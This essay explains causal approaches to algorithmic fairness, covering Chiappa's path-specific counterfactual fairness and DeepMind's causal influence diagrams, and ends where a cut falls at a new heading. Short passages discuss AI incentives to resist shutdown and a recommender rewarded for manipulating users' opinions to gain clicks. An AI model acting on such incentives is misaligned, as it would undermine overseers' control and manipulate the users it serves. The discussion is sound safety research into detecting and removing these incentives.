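# Silvia Chiappa's causal account of fairness and DeepMind's research on agent incentives

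## Chiappa's account of unfair causal paths, 2018–2019

Silvia Chiappa, a machine-learning researcher at DeepMind in London, defines unfairness as the influence of a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, along an unfair causal path. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, the group behind DeepMind's research on agent incentives, use a related kind of diagram, the causal influence diagram, to work out what training rewards an AI system for responding to or controlling. The two lines of work use the same mathematics and cite each other, and a joint paper combined them in 2022.

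### The Berkeley case and the causal vocabulary

The standard example in this field comes from the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate departments admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible and found few. Of the 85 departments they could test, four showed a significant shortfall of women (26 in all) and six a significant shortfall of men (64 in all). Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, reprint the figures for the six largest departments. Department A admitted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female applicants, but 825 men and only 108 women applied there.

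A causal graph of the case has four variables: gender (A), qualifications (Q), department choice (D) and the admission decision (Y). Arrows representing direct causes run from A to D, and from A, Q and D to Y. Gender therefore affects the decision through two causal paths, A → Y and A → D → Y. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2019) considers the direct path unfair because it represents the college treating a man and a woman differently when they have the same qualifications and choose the same department. The path through department choice is not unfair as far as the college is concerned.

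A structural causal model adds to the causal graph a function for each variable and a probability distribution over the unmodelled factors, which are everything about a person that the graph leaves out. It supports two operations that admission records alone do not. An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the function for A with the fixed value a, leaves the other functions unchanged, and lets the change affect the variables downstream. A counterfactual applies an intervention to one person. To compute it, we infer her unmodelled factors from her records, intervene, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed.

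The graph also determines which variables are statistically independent, through a rule called d-separation. Two variables are independent, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. A known variable on a path blocks it unless the variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is known.

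*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) uses the example of a music degree to show that hiding a sensitive attribute from a model can create the unfairness it was meant to prevent. In the example, aptitude raises both an entry test score and a final score, and discrimination lowers women's entry scores. Gender and final score are independent because the entry score is a collider on the path between them. A predictor that uses only the entry score opens that path and underestimates women's final scores. In the linear version of the example, a predictor that also uses gender can subtract the effect of discrimination and recover aptitude exactly.

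To measure the influence along one path, suppose the admissions committee sees a woman whose department choice is nonetheless the one she would have made as a man. Write Y(a, D(a′)) for that decision, with a for female and a′ for male. The path-specific effect along the direct arrow is

E[Y(a, D(a′))] − E[Y(a′)],

where E is the population average and Y(a′) is the decision with gender set to male along both paths. If no unrecorded factor confounds the relationships, ordinary data suffice for the first term:

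E[Y(a, D(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, q, d] · p(d | a′) · p(q), summed over q and d.

This takes women's admission rates in each department and weights them by men's pattern of applications. Any other group of paths is handled the same way, by setting the attribute to a along the chosen paths and to a′ along the rest. For larger graphs, Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in a preprint with the same title as Chiappa's later paper, give a rule that works backwards from Y one arrow at a time. In a linear model, the calculation is to multiply the coefficients along each chosen path and add the products.

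Chiappa's definition modifies the one in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which requires that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been had their sensitive attribute been different. Kusner and colleagues wanted a guarantee for individuals, because a rule that only equalises averages under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) could let unfair treatment of some women be offset by favourable treatment of others. Their criterion counts the attribute's effect along every causal path. In the Berkeley case, it compares a woman with the man she would have been, and that man might have applied to mechanical engineering instead. Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness changes her gender only along A → Y and leaves her in the department she chose.

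### Correcting one person's record

Chiappa's method trains an ordinary model of how the data arose and makes its corrections at the moment of prediction. It has four steps.

1. Draw the causal graph, label its paths fair or unfair, and pick a baseline value of the sensitive attribute (male, in the Berkeley case).
2. For each person who does not have the baseline value, infer the unmodelled factors behind the recorded variables.
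3. Recompute every variable that the attribute affects along an unfair path, with the attribute set to the baseline on the unfair links and the person's own unmodelled factors put back in.
4. Predict the outcome from the corrected values, again with the baseline on any unfair direct link.

Some invented numbers serve as an illustration. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let D measure how easy a department is to enter, and let Y be an admission score:

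D = 5 − 2A + ε

Y = 10 + 2Q + 4D − 6A

Here ε is the unmodelled factors behind department choice, and the equation for Y omits its own noise term, which averages zero. For a woman with Q = 16 and D = 4, the uncorrected prediction is 10 + 32 + 16 − 6 = 52. If only the direct path is unfair, the method drops the −6 and predicts 58. If the path through department choice is unfair too, the method first calculates ε = 4 − 3 = 1, meaning she chose a somewhat easier department than women do on average. Her corrected department value is 5 + 1 = 6, and the prediction is 10 + 32 + 24 = 66. Counterfactual fairness also gives 66, since this graph has no other causal path from gender. The path-specific effects are −6 for the direct path and 4 × (−2) = −8 for the other, which together account for the 14-point difference between 52 and 66.

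Chiappa claims that keeping that ε is her method's advantage over earlier work. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser had proposed constraining the unfair effect during training and then averaging over every variable downstream of an unfair link. In the example, with both paths unfair and the other coefficients unchanged, their procedure would set D to 5 for everybody and give this woman 62. She would lose four points that come from her own choice of department, not from her gender.

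If the true process contains a non-linear term that the linear model lacks, the inferred factors absorb that term and differ systematically between men and women, so the correction reintroduces the unfairness. To address this, Chiappa uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one infers hidden variables from the data and the other generates data from them. She gives each variable that needs correcting its own hidden variable and adds a training penalty, weighted by β, when the hidden variables' distributions differ between the two groups.

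She tested this on two public datasets. The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was the sensitive attribute, and she counted both the direct path and the paths through marital status as unfair. Accuracy was 82.7% without correction. With correction, it fell from 81.2% to 73.4% as β rose from 0 to 10,000. At β = 5,000, where accuracy was around 78%, the hidden variables looked similar for women and men, so she took this as the fair level. Nabi and Shpitser's approach reached only 73.8% even when its constraint was too loose to have any effect, so its loss of accuracy came from the averaging rather than the fairness constraint. On German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy stayed at 76.0% regardless of β, though a test set of 300 people is unlikely to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

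The comparison with Nabi and Shpitser is persuasive. The argument that the result is fair is weaker, because it relies on histograms that look similar and on a causal graph that Chiappa took from the earlier paper.

### Unfairness in the data, and the COMPAS dispute

Chiappa and William Isaac, also at DeepMind, shifted the question of fairness from the model to the process that produced its training data. They consider a dataset unfair if that process contains an unfair causal path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome or to any of the recorded features. They are also less sure than the earlier paper that the influence of department choice is fair. Rejecting women more often because of where they apply may be fair if the question is what the college is responsible for. It looks unfair if society has discouraged women from applying elsewhere, and Bickel and colleagues had concluded that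 upbringing and schooling steer women towards more crowded and less well funded fields. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments women prefer, the arrow D → Y would itself be unfair.

Which statistical test of a model makes sense depends on which paths are labeled unfair. If every path from A to Y is unfair, predictions should be independent of A, a condition called demographic parity. If every path is fair, it is enough that the model errs equally often for each group, or that a given prediction means the same thing for each group (calibration). If even one path is unfair, these last two conditions are inadequate tests, because a model that reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly would pass both while also reproducing the unfair influence.

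Chiappa and Isaac apply this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black and 23.5% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of black and 47.7% of white defendants low risk. Equivant, which makes the tool, replied that the scores were calibrated, and later analyses supported this. They also showed that no imperfect tool can have both equal error rates and calibration when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, as they did here (52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants). Many took this for an unavoidable trade-off.

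Chiappa and Isaac consider the trade-off irrelevant because neither criterion fits the case. Police concentrate patrols and stops on a few neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white, so race affects both a defendant's count of prior arrests and the chance that a new offence enters the record. On this account, the gap between 52% and 39% is partly a result of policing. However, Chiappa and Isaac present their causal graph only as a possible one and estimate no effects from the COMPAS data. They show that both sides were testing for the wrong thing if these causal paths exist and are unfair.

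### What the approach takes for granted

All of this needs a causal graph, a requirement Chiappa lists as a limitation that future work should relax. Even a correct graph may not be enough. Suppose family wealth, which is missing from the records, affects both which department people choose and whether they get in. The direct effect of gender is then non-identifiable, meaning that it cannot be determined from the recorded variables, however much data there is. Chiappa and Gillam suggest learning the missing distributions with latent-variable methods, but this relies on a modelling assumption instead of evidence. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) also shows that models with independent noise terms, which Chiappa's second step relies on, often cannot capture the correct counterfactuals.

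Defenders reply that every fairness criterion makes causal assumptions and that theirs are at least explicit, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues. Kusner and colleagues add that when experts propose rival causal models, one can require approximate fairness in all of them at once. This helps when there are only a few candidate graphs, but not when everyone has overlooked a confounder.

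The labels raise a different problem, which the philosopher Lily Hu described in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), criticizing Chiappa and Gillam's method by name. Suppose Jamal is a black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly black school. His white counterpart could be a student at the same school with a 3.9, after adjusting for that school's racial gap in grades, or a student at the mostly white school nearby with a 3.82, after adjusting for the national gap. Both gaps are real, and neither causal reasoning nor intuition determines which to use. Hu suspects that people adjust the labels until the results match what they already think is just, in which case the causal method adds little.

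Chiappa's procedure does produce an answer here, using whatever gap the training data contain. Whoever picks the dataset therefore also picks Jamal's counterpart, usually without arguing for the choice. Hu's broader suspicion seems only half right. Chiappa and Isaac grant that labelling takes ethical and sociological judgement and that data may not settle it. But two people who disagree about Berkeley can still use the graph to find out that they disagree about A → D and agree about A → Y, which they couldn't learn from the figures of 44% and 35% alone.

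### Can race or gender be a cause?

An older objection is that only something an experimenter could manipulate can be a cause, which rules out race and sex. The statistician Paul Holland stated it in this form in 1986, and *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about it. Some prefer to ask about interventions on things like education or income, through which race has its effects.

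The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann also rejects race as a treatment that one could apply to an otherwise identical person, but for another reason. In Kohler-Hausmann (2019), *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, she accepts that audit studies avoid the practical limits by varying the signs of race on otherwise identical applications, but she objects that this reduces race to its signs. If race is a social position that slavery, segregation and their aftermath created, no two people can differ in race alone. In her view, discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates, so no measured effect could establish it without a moral theory of what the racial category is.

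In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this objection to the Berkeley graph. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism can be changed without altering the others. This assumption works if gender and department choice are separate, but not if the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what gender is. In that case, the arrow from gender (A) to department choice (D) represents a constitutive relation, like that between being Catholic and believing in the resurrection, rather than a causal one. Switching gender while holding department choice fixed then changes what gender means. If they are right, Chiappa's calculation can still be done, but the number it produces for the "direct path" no longer isolates the effect of gender.

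Several replies replace race itself as the cause with something easier to vary, such as the decision-maker's perception of race, its separate components, or the signals of it. Kusner and colleagues read experiments with randomised names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, such as its perception, and see no conflict with race being a cause. The substitution works well for the direct path but poorly for the indirect ones, because an admissions officer's perception of an applicant's gender cannot have influenced which department she applied to months before.

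Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer a more ambitious defence by comparing race to the colour red. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. The two explanations are compatible because they describe one cause at two levels of detail. Race is likewise at a higher level than the attributes and relations that constitute it. Nobody can change race without changing some of these, but this is no more a problem than being unable to change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. The modeller has to state which low-level attributes make up race, and others can then dispute the list.

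This answers the objection that causal talk about race is incoherent. But it does not leave Chiappa's graph as it was, because someone must now decide whether department choice is part of what constitutes gender or one of its effects, and the verdict on the college may depend on the answer.

### What each blocked path costs

Someone who accepts the graph and the labels will still want to know the price of acting on them. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure it path by path. Let S be a set of blocked effects and Ŷ(S) the most accurate predictor that blocks them. The path-specific excess loss of going from S to a larger set S′ is

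E[L(Ŷ(S′), Y)] − E[L(Ŷ(S), Y)],

where L is the prediction error. Blocking the direct effect, then the indirect, then the spurious one (the association that runs through common causes) gives three losses that add up to the total. The split depends on the order, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over all six orders, which yields the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint cost. They then divide the reduction in group disparity by the loss, to show how much fairness each path buys per unit of accuracy. Their predictors must also keep the effects along permitted paths at the level found in the recorded outcome, since blocking an unfair path can otherwise shift its effect to a fair one.

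Counting spurious effects at all departs from Chiappa and Isaac, who regard the non-causal paths that produce them as harmless. In their example, educational background affects both an applicant's religion and a hiring decision, so religion and hiring are correlated even though the employer looks only at education.

On US census data from 2018, with gender as the attribute and salary as the outcome, blocking the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, while blocking the direct effect gave the largest reduction in disparity relative to the accuracy lost. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. But accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes, so where those outcomes carry an unfair influence, part of the measured loss comes from removing that influence. The same applies to the drop in accuracy from 82.7% to about 78% in Chiappa's results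 on the Adult data.

In their COMPAS results, blocking the direct effect of race barely reduced how well the scores ranked defendants by risk. Blocking the indirect effect, which runs through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, lowered a standard measure of that ranking by about 12%. Of the two routes that Chiappa and Isaac drew from race to recorded reoffending, the one through criminal records therefore matters far more to prediction. A court would also find it harder to agree on whether that route is fair.

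## From labelled paths to incentives, 2019–2021

Chiappa's method corrects a model's predictions about particular people. Everitt, Carey and colleagues ask whether a system's training objective rewards unfair decisions in the first place. If it does, correcting one model will not change what the next one learns. The tools for answering this question came from AI safety research. In his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls discussing with Everitt in 2019 how Judea Pearl's causal models might help with safety problems, such as a system having a reason to resist being switched off.

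### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt's group predicts what a trained system will do using influence diagrams, which decision analysts have long used to help people make better decisions. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decisions and the utility it is trained to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable before deciding.

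The decision has no structural function until someone supplies a policy, a rule for turning observations into decisions. Adding a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as they do in Chiappa's papers. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected utility given what the agent observes. For a classifier, the decision is the prediction and the utility is its accuracy.

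The important step for fairness is to look at what all optimal policies have in common. If they all treat people unfairly, the fault lies in the objective and the inputs, and a developer can find this out before training anything.

### Two universities

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, cite Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness and offer an alternative to labelling paths. It relies on the observation incentive. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable X if

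V\*(with X → D) > V\*(without X → D),

where D is now the agent's decision and V\* is the highest expected utility it can achieve. In other words, seeing X before deciding would help.

Their running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. It also receives an estimate of walking distance, but the tracker calculates this from the step count alone, so the estimate adds no information. The graph is enough to show this, because an observation can be useful only if it is requisite, meaning that an unblocked path connects it to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations. The step count is requisite, but the distance estimate is not, because the step count blocks its only path to fitness.

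Everitt and colleagues then return to the Berkeley case. They point out that, on Chiappa's account, the path through department choice is fair if the university is using that information to fit the right number of students into each department, and unfair if it is lowering admission rates in the departments where women tend to apply. They imagine one university of each kind. Both want students who will perform well, both use department choice in their decisions, and both have the same causal path from gender through department choice to admission.

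The two universities have different utilities. At the first, gender affects utility only through department choice, which the university already knows, so learning an applicant's gender would not help it. The second covertly wants to skew the gender balance of its students, so it has a reason to infer gender from department choice. This may make it guilty of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute.

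Everitt and colleagues admit that an outsider may be unable to find out a university's objectives, and they compare this to the difficulty of labelling paths correctly. They expect the method to work better for machine learning, where developers know the objective and the inputs because they chose them.

That is an advantage, but the result depends on how the objective is written. If the second university dropped its gender target and set low quotas for the departments that women prefer, it could admit the same people as before. Gender would no longer be part of its utility, so the observation incentive would disappear, but Chiappa and Isaac's analysis would still count the effect of department choice on admission as unfair.

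### Response incentives and the car-accident example

An agent can also have an observation incentive for information it has no way of getting. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a pilot who has an observation incentive for altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. They introduced the response incentive because they wanted a concept tied to what changes the decision.

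A variable X has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some value x and some setting ε of the unmodelled factors such that

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

D_x is the decision after the intervention do(X = x), with the policy held fixed. For D_x to differ from the original decision, X must affect something the agent observes, and that observation must be requisite.

Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Developers would want an AI system to have one for its shutdown button, but usually not for race.

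In the paper's fairness example, a classifier predicts a driver's risk of an accident, and its accuracy depends on which accidents are recorded. Age affects how many accidents people have. Race affects where they live, and their address affects how many of their accidents are recorded, but not how many they have. Marital status affects none of this. The classifier's only inputs are marital status and address.

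| Attribute | Would observing it help? | Can there be a response incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, it affects accidents | No, it affects nothing the classifier sees |
| Marital status | No, it carries no information about accidents | No, an optimal classifier can ignore it |
| Race | No, the address already carries the information | Yes, through the address |

Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can violate counterfactual fairness only if the sensitive attribute is one of its direct or indirect causes. That test rules out age as a source of unfairness, but not marital status or race. The response incentive narrows the candidates to race, because using marital status is possible but brings no reward.

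Carey and colleagues also consider combining the two concepts, so that an objective counts as rewarding unfairness only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. By that standard the accident classifier's objective does not reward unfairness, since no attribute in the table has both. That conclusion is hard to accept. In their example race has no effect on accidents, yet the classifier learns to rate people from some neighbourhoods as worse drivers because more of their accidents are on file. Chiappa and Isaac's account of COMPAS has the same structure, with police patrols in place of accident records. The combined test misses the problem because race adds no information about the record once the classifier has the address.

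Carey and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the path through the address as fair or unfair would settle the matter. They note that one could defend address as a reasonable predictor of accidents, in which case counterfactual fairness is too strict. They cite Chiappa's paper and the one she wrote with Isaac for the method of judging each path separately, and leave a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work.

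### The graphical test and the grade predictor

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) combined material from the two preprints. They reduced the test for a response incentive to deleting the information link from every observation in the diagram that is not requisite, then checking whether a directed path still runs from the variable to the decision. If such a path remains, at least one model with that graph has a response incentive on the variable; otherwise, none can.

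In their example, a university predicts applicants' future grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and, in turn, their university grade. Gender is assumed to have no effect on grades. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

Gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy

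This is the path that could make gender useful. The predicted grade is a collider on it, and the test treats the predicted grade as known, so the path is open there. But the high school is also known, and it blocks the path one step later. Gender's other route to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, which blocks it because it is known. Gender is therefore not requisite, and its link to the predicted grade is removed. The high school keeps its link because it is directly connected to education and so to the grade. This leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

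The first half of the test holds because any optimal policy can be changed to treat every non-requisite observation as if it always had the same value. This does not lower expected utility, because those observations add no useful information to the requisite ones, so the new policy is also optimal. It depends only on requisite observations. If X affects none of them, no intervention on X can change the decision, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to X. For the second half, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the information along the remaining path is so useful that every optimal policy must respond to it.

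Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. Because counterfactual fairness counts every causal path from a sensitive attribute, such as race, to the prediction, the theorem does not distinguish fair paths from unfair ones. They note that the same strategy would work for other definitions of fairness, by checking whether a given kind of unfairness occurs under all optimal policies.

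They redesign the predictor by removing its access to the applicant's high school. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. They do not discuss the loss of accuracy. The only input left is gender, which is assumed not to help predict grades, so an optimal predictor may as well predict the same grade for every applicant. A real system would have other inputs, but many of those would also depend on race. Chiappa's method would keep the high school as an input and correct for the part of its influence that someone had judged unfair.

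The redesign also shows how much the analysis changed between 2019 and 2021. The 2021 analysis keeps the observation incentive under an older name, value of information. When the predictor has the high school as an input, adding race would not improve its predictions, yet the objective rewards counterfactual unfairness. Removing the high school makes race useful for prediction, but the objective then no longer rewards unfairness. Everitt and colleagues conclude that value of information is less closely related to counterfactual fairness. They still consider it useful as a warning, because if some remaining input turns out to correlate with race, the redesigned predictor will use that correlation.

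### Instrumental control and the recommender

The safety half of the paper concerns what an agent's decision affects. Its example is a recommender system trained to maximise clicks on the posts it chooses for a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions influence the clicks. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system could gain clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

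A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, the agent's decision can affect its expected utility by way of X. Let d\* be the decision that an optimal policy makes after observing o, and let d be some alternative. The condition is

E[U(d\*, X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U(d\*, X(d\*)) | o].

The left side is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under d and everything else follows from d\*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility. The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility.

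This is the mathematics of path-specific effects. The effect of gender on admission through department choice is E[Y(a′, D(a))] − E[Y(a′)], where D is again department choice. Replacing gender with the posts, department choice with the user's opinions and admission with clicks gives the difference between the two sides of the condition above. Pearl calls this quantity a natural indirect effect, and Everitt and colleagues identify their incentive with it.

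Suppose, with invented numbers, that calm posts get 10 clicks and divisive posts get 13 because they agitate the user. Divisive posts are then the optimal choice. If the user instead had the opinions that calm posts would have produced, the divisive posts would get only 8 clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the example, the reward becomes 10 for calm posts and 8 for divisive ones, so the system chooses the calm posts. The predictions must leave out any change of opinion caused by earlier posts. One way to do this is to train the model on posts offered one at a time.

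If a calm user instead clicks on divisive posts 11 times, the redesigned system chooses the divisive posts, since 11 is more than 10, and the user still becomes agitated. The system has no incentive to influence the user but does so as a side effect. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of the 2020 version, raised this problem. Everitt's group agreed and renamed the control incentive the "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that it covers only influence that serves as a means to utility. Carey later defined a separate concept, the impact incentive, which includes side effects.

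### What the 2021 paper cites and defers

*Agent Incentives* uses a path-specific effect to study manipulation, but a criterion covering all paths to study fairness. Everitt and colleagues leave a path-specific fairness criterion to future work, and the joint 2022 paper provides one. They cite Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) and Nabi and Shpitser on path-specific effects. They thank Chiappa for her feedback but cite none of her papers.

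Chiappa appears in the acknowledgements of both preprints. The 2019 preprint cites *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, and the 2020 preprint cites both that paper and *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. A reader who saw only the 2021 paper's reference list would underestimate the contact between the two lines of work.

### Limits

Like Chiappa's method, the incentive tests need a known causal graph. Everitt and colleagues reply that much of the graph follows from design choices. Developers do control the information links and the utility, but the arrow from race to high school is a claim about society, and such claims cause most of the disagreement in fairness cases.

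The theorems also apply only to diagrams with a single decision. Such diagrams cover ordinary prediction tasks, and can cover an agent that acts many times if one treats the choice of its whole policy as the decision. They work less well when several learning components adapt to each other. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control its environment, although the environment does not meet the single-decision test.

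The analysis also assumes that policies are optimal. Everitt and colleagues call this almost always unrealistic, but defend it as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. The absence of a response incentive guarantees that at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair, but training may not find it. For example, a grade predictor trained on a few hundred students could learn a chance correlation with gender and use it, even though its objective doesn't reward this in the long run.

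Finally, a path in the graph shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Knowing the high school counts the same whether it improves the prediction slightly or doubles its accuracy. Everitt and colleagues expect, by analogy with a known result about d-separation, that an incentive will exist in almost all models where the graph permits one. But that incentive may be too weak to notice, and a developer cannot use these tests to decide which of several incentives to remove first.

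## The joint paper on unfairness introduced by training, 2022

When a model treats two groups differently, it may be repeating a difference in its training labels, or training may have introduced the difference. Neither line of work had separated these cases. Chiappa and Isaac asked whether the data were unfair, while the 2021 incentive analysis examined whether optimal decisions respond to race, regardless of the labels. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst of the Alan Turing Institute, Carey, Chiappa and Everitt measure what training adds. Their method, proving theorems about what all optimal predictors have in common, comes from the incentives research. The path-specific approach to fairness and one of the main examples come from Chiappa's work.

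### Gaps in labels and gaps in predictions

The paper's basic measure, introduced total variation (ITV), compares the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels:

ITV = |E[Ŷ | a₁] − E[Ŷ | a₀]| − |E[Y | a₁] − E[Y | a₀]|

Here Y is the label, Ŷ the prediction, a₁ the marginalised group and a₀ the baseline group. A positive value means the predictions differ more between the groups than the labels do.

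Suppose a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test, and its only input is their degree, which is either maths or statistics. Maths graduates make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time, and statistics graduates 49%. The pass rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, a gap of 0.012.

Whether training widens this gap depends on the loss function, which scores the model's errors. Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability of passing, 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, and the gap stays at 0.012. Zero-one loss counts only whether a yes-or-no prediction is right, so the best policy is to predict that every maths graduate passes and every statistics graduate fails. The model then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, which increases the gap by 0.588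 to 0.6.

ITV is related to the two statistical tests from the COMPAS dispute. A model that errs equally often for each group cannot have positive ITV if the labels are yes-or-no, and a calibrated model cannot have negative ITV if its predictions are yes-or-no. But a model can fail the equal-error test and still introduce no disparity, as the squared-error version does here. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) had already defined a similar quantity and linked it to equal error rates, on the assumption that the recorded data can be trusted. The joint paper's newer contribution is its account of when training rewards a wider gap.

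Zero ITV is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that copies biased labels also has zero ITV. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) makes this point about COMPAS using a related measure. It finds almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, although false positive rates differ widely between groups.

### When training rewards a wider gap

A badly chosen predictor can widen the gap in almost any setting, so Ashurst and colleagues ask when every optimal predictor widens it. If any loss function is allowed, this is possible for a given graph if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, meaning that an unblocked path joins them.

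If no requisite feature is connected to the attribute, some optimal predictor uses only features that are independent of the attribute. Its average prediction is the same for every group, so it cannot widen the gap. Conversely, for every graph in which a requisite feature is connected to the attribute, the proof constructs a model where the gap widens. In the simplest construction, a feature matches the attribute exactly and the label is positive with probability 0.51 for one group and 0.49 for the other. Under zero-one loss, the optimal predictor labels everyone in the first group positive and everyone in the second negative, which widens the gap from 0.02 to 1.

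A response incentive requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision, but here it is enough for the attribute and a feature to share a common cause. Many real systems will meet this condition.

A developer can often do better by changing the loss. Squared error and cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, both reward predicting the expected label given the features. With such a loss, every optimal predictor can have positive ITV only if the sensitive attribute is also not a feature and is still d-connected to the loss given the features. In other words, the attribute must have value of information.

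The proof is short. If X stands for the features, the average prediction for group a is

E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | X] | a ].

If the attribute is one of the features, or gives no information about the label beyond what they provide, the inner term equals E[Y | X, a] and the expression becomes E[Y | a]. Each group's average prediction then matches its average label. This is why squared error introduces no unfairness in the hiring example, where gender affects the test result only through the degree, which is one of the model's inputs.

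Value of information is therefore central to introduced total variation, although Everitt and colleagues had played it down in 2021. This partly vindicates the 2019 concept of an observation incentive.

### The music test

An example adapted from Chiappa and Isaac shows that predictions can differ by gender even when the labels do not. A music course has equal numbers of men and women, who are equally talented. The final test is passed by 95% of students with high aptitude and 5% of those with low aptitude. The model has to predict this result from an initial test that is biased against women. All men with high aptitude pass the initial test, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Students with low aptitude, of either gender, pass it 5% of the time.

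Overall, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test. Under zero-one loss, the optimal model predicts that the same people will pass the final one, so ITV is 0.05. Switching to squared error only reduces ITV to 0.04, but adding gender as a feature removes it.

| | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
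| Men who failed | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women who failed | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ITV | 0.04 | 0 |

(Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who failed, but the pass rates they assume give 0.05, and the gap closes only with that figure.)

Adding gender as an input helps because the same test result means different things for men and women. No man with high aptitude fails the initial test, so a man who fails must have low aptitude, but a woman who fails still has almost a one-in-ten chance of high aptitude. A model without gender as an input has to average the two cases. The joint paper thus extends Chiappa and Isaac's result for linear models to non-linear ones.

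Women who passed the initial test may still object, because their prediction falls from 0.905 to 0.903, while a man with the same result gets 0.907. The test is less accurate for women, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence of their aptitude. The higher predictions for women who failed make up for this on average, but they don't help a talented woman who passed, since ITV is a measure of groups and provides no guarantee for individuals.

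The benefit also disappears if someone uses a threshold to turn the predictions into decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone who passed the initial test is accepted and everyone who failed is rejected, whether or not the model uses gender, and the gap is 0.05 again. Ashurst and colleagues point out that accepting each person with their predicted probability would avoid this. Few applicants would welcome a lottery, so the result is more useful where the output is naturally a quantity, such as an insurance payout.

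Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, examine the cut-off separately. They define the margin complement as the yes-or-no decision minus the score it is based on. They use it to divide the gap in decisions, for each path, into a part already present in the score and a part added by rounding the score. On the COMPAS data, with a cut-off at 50% risk, rounding made a pronounced difference along the direct, indirect and spurious paths. They argue that regulators who permit an effect along some path should also say whether a decision rule may amplify it.

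### Effects that move to a fair path

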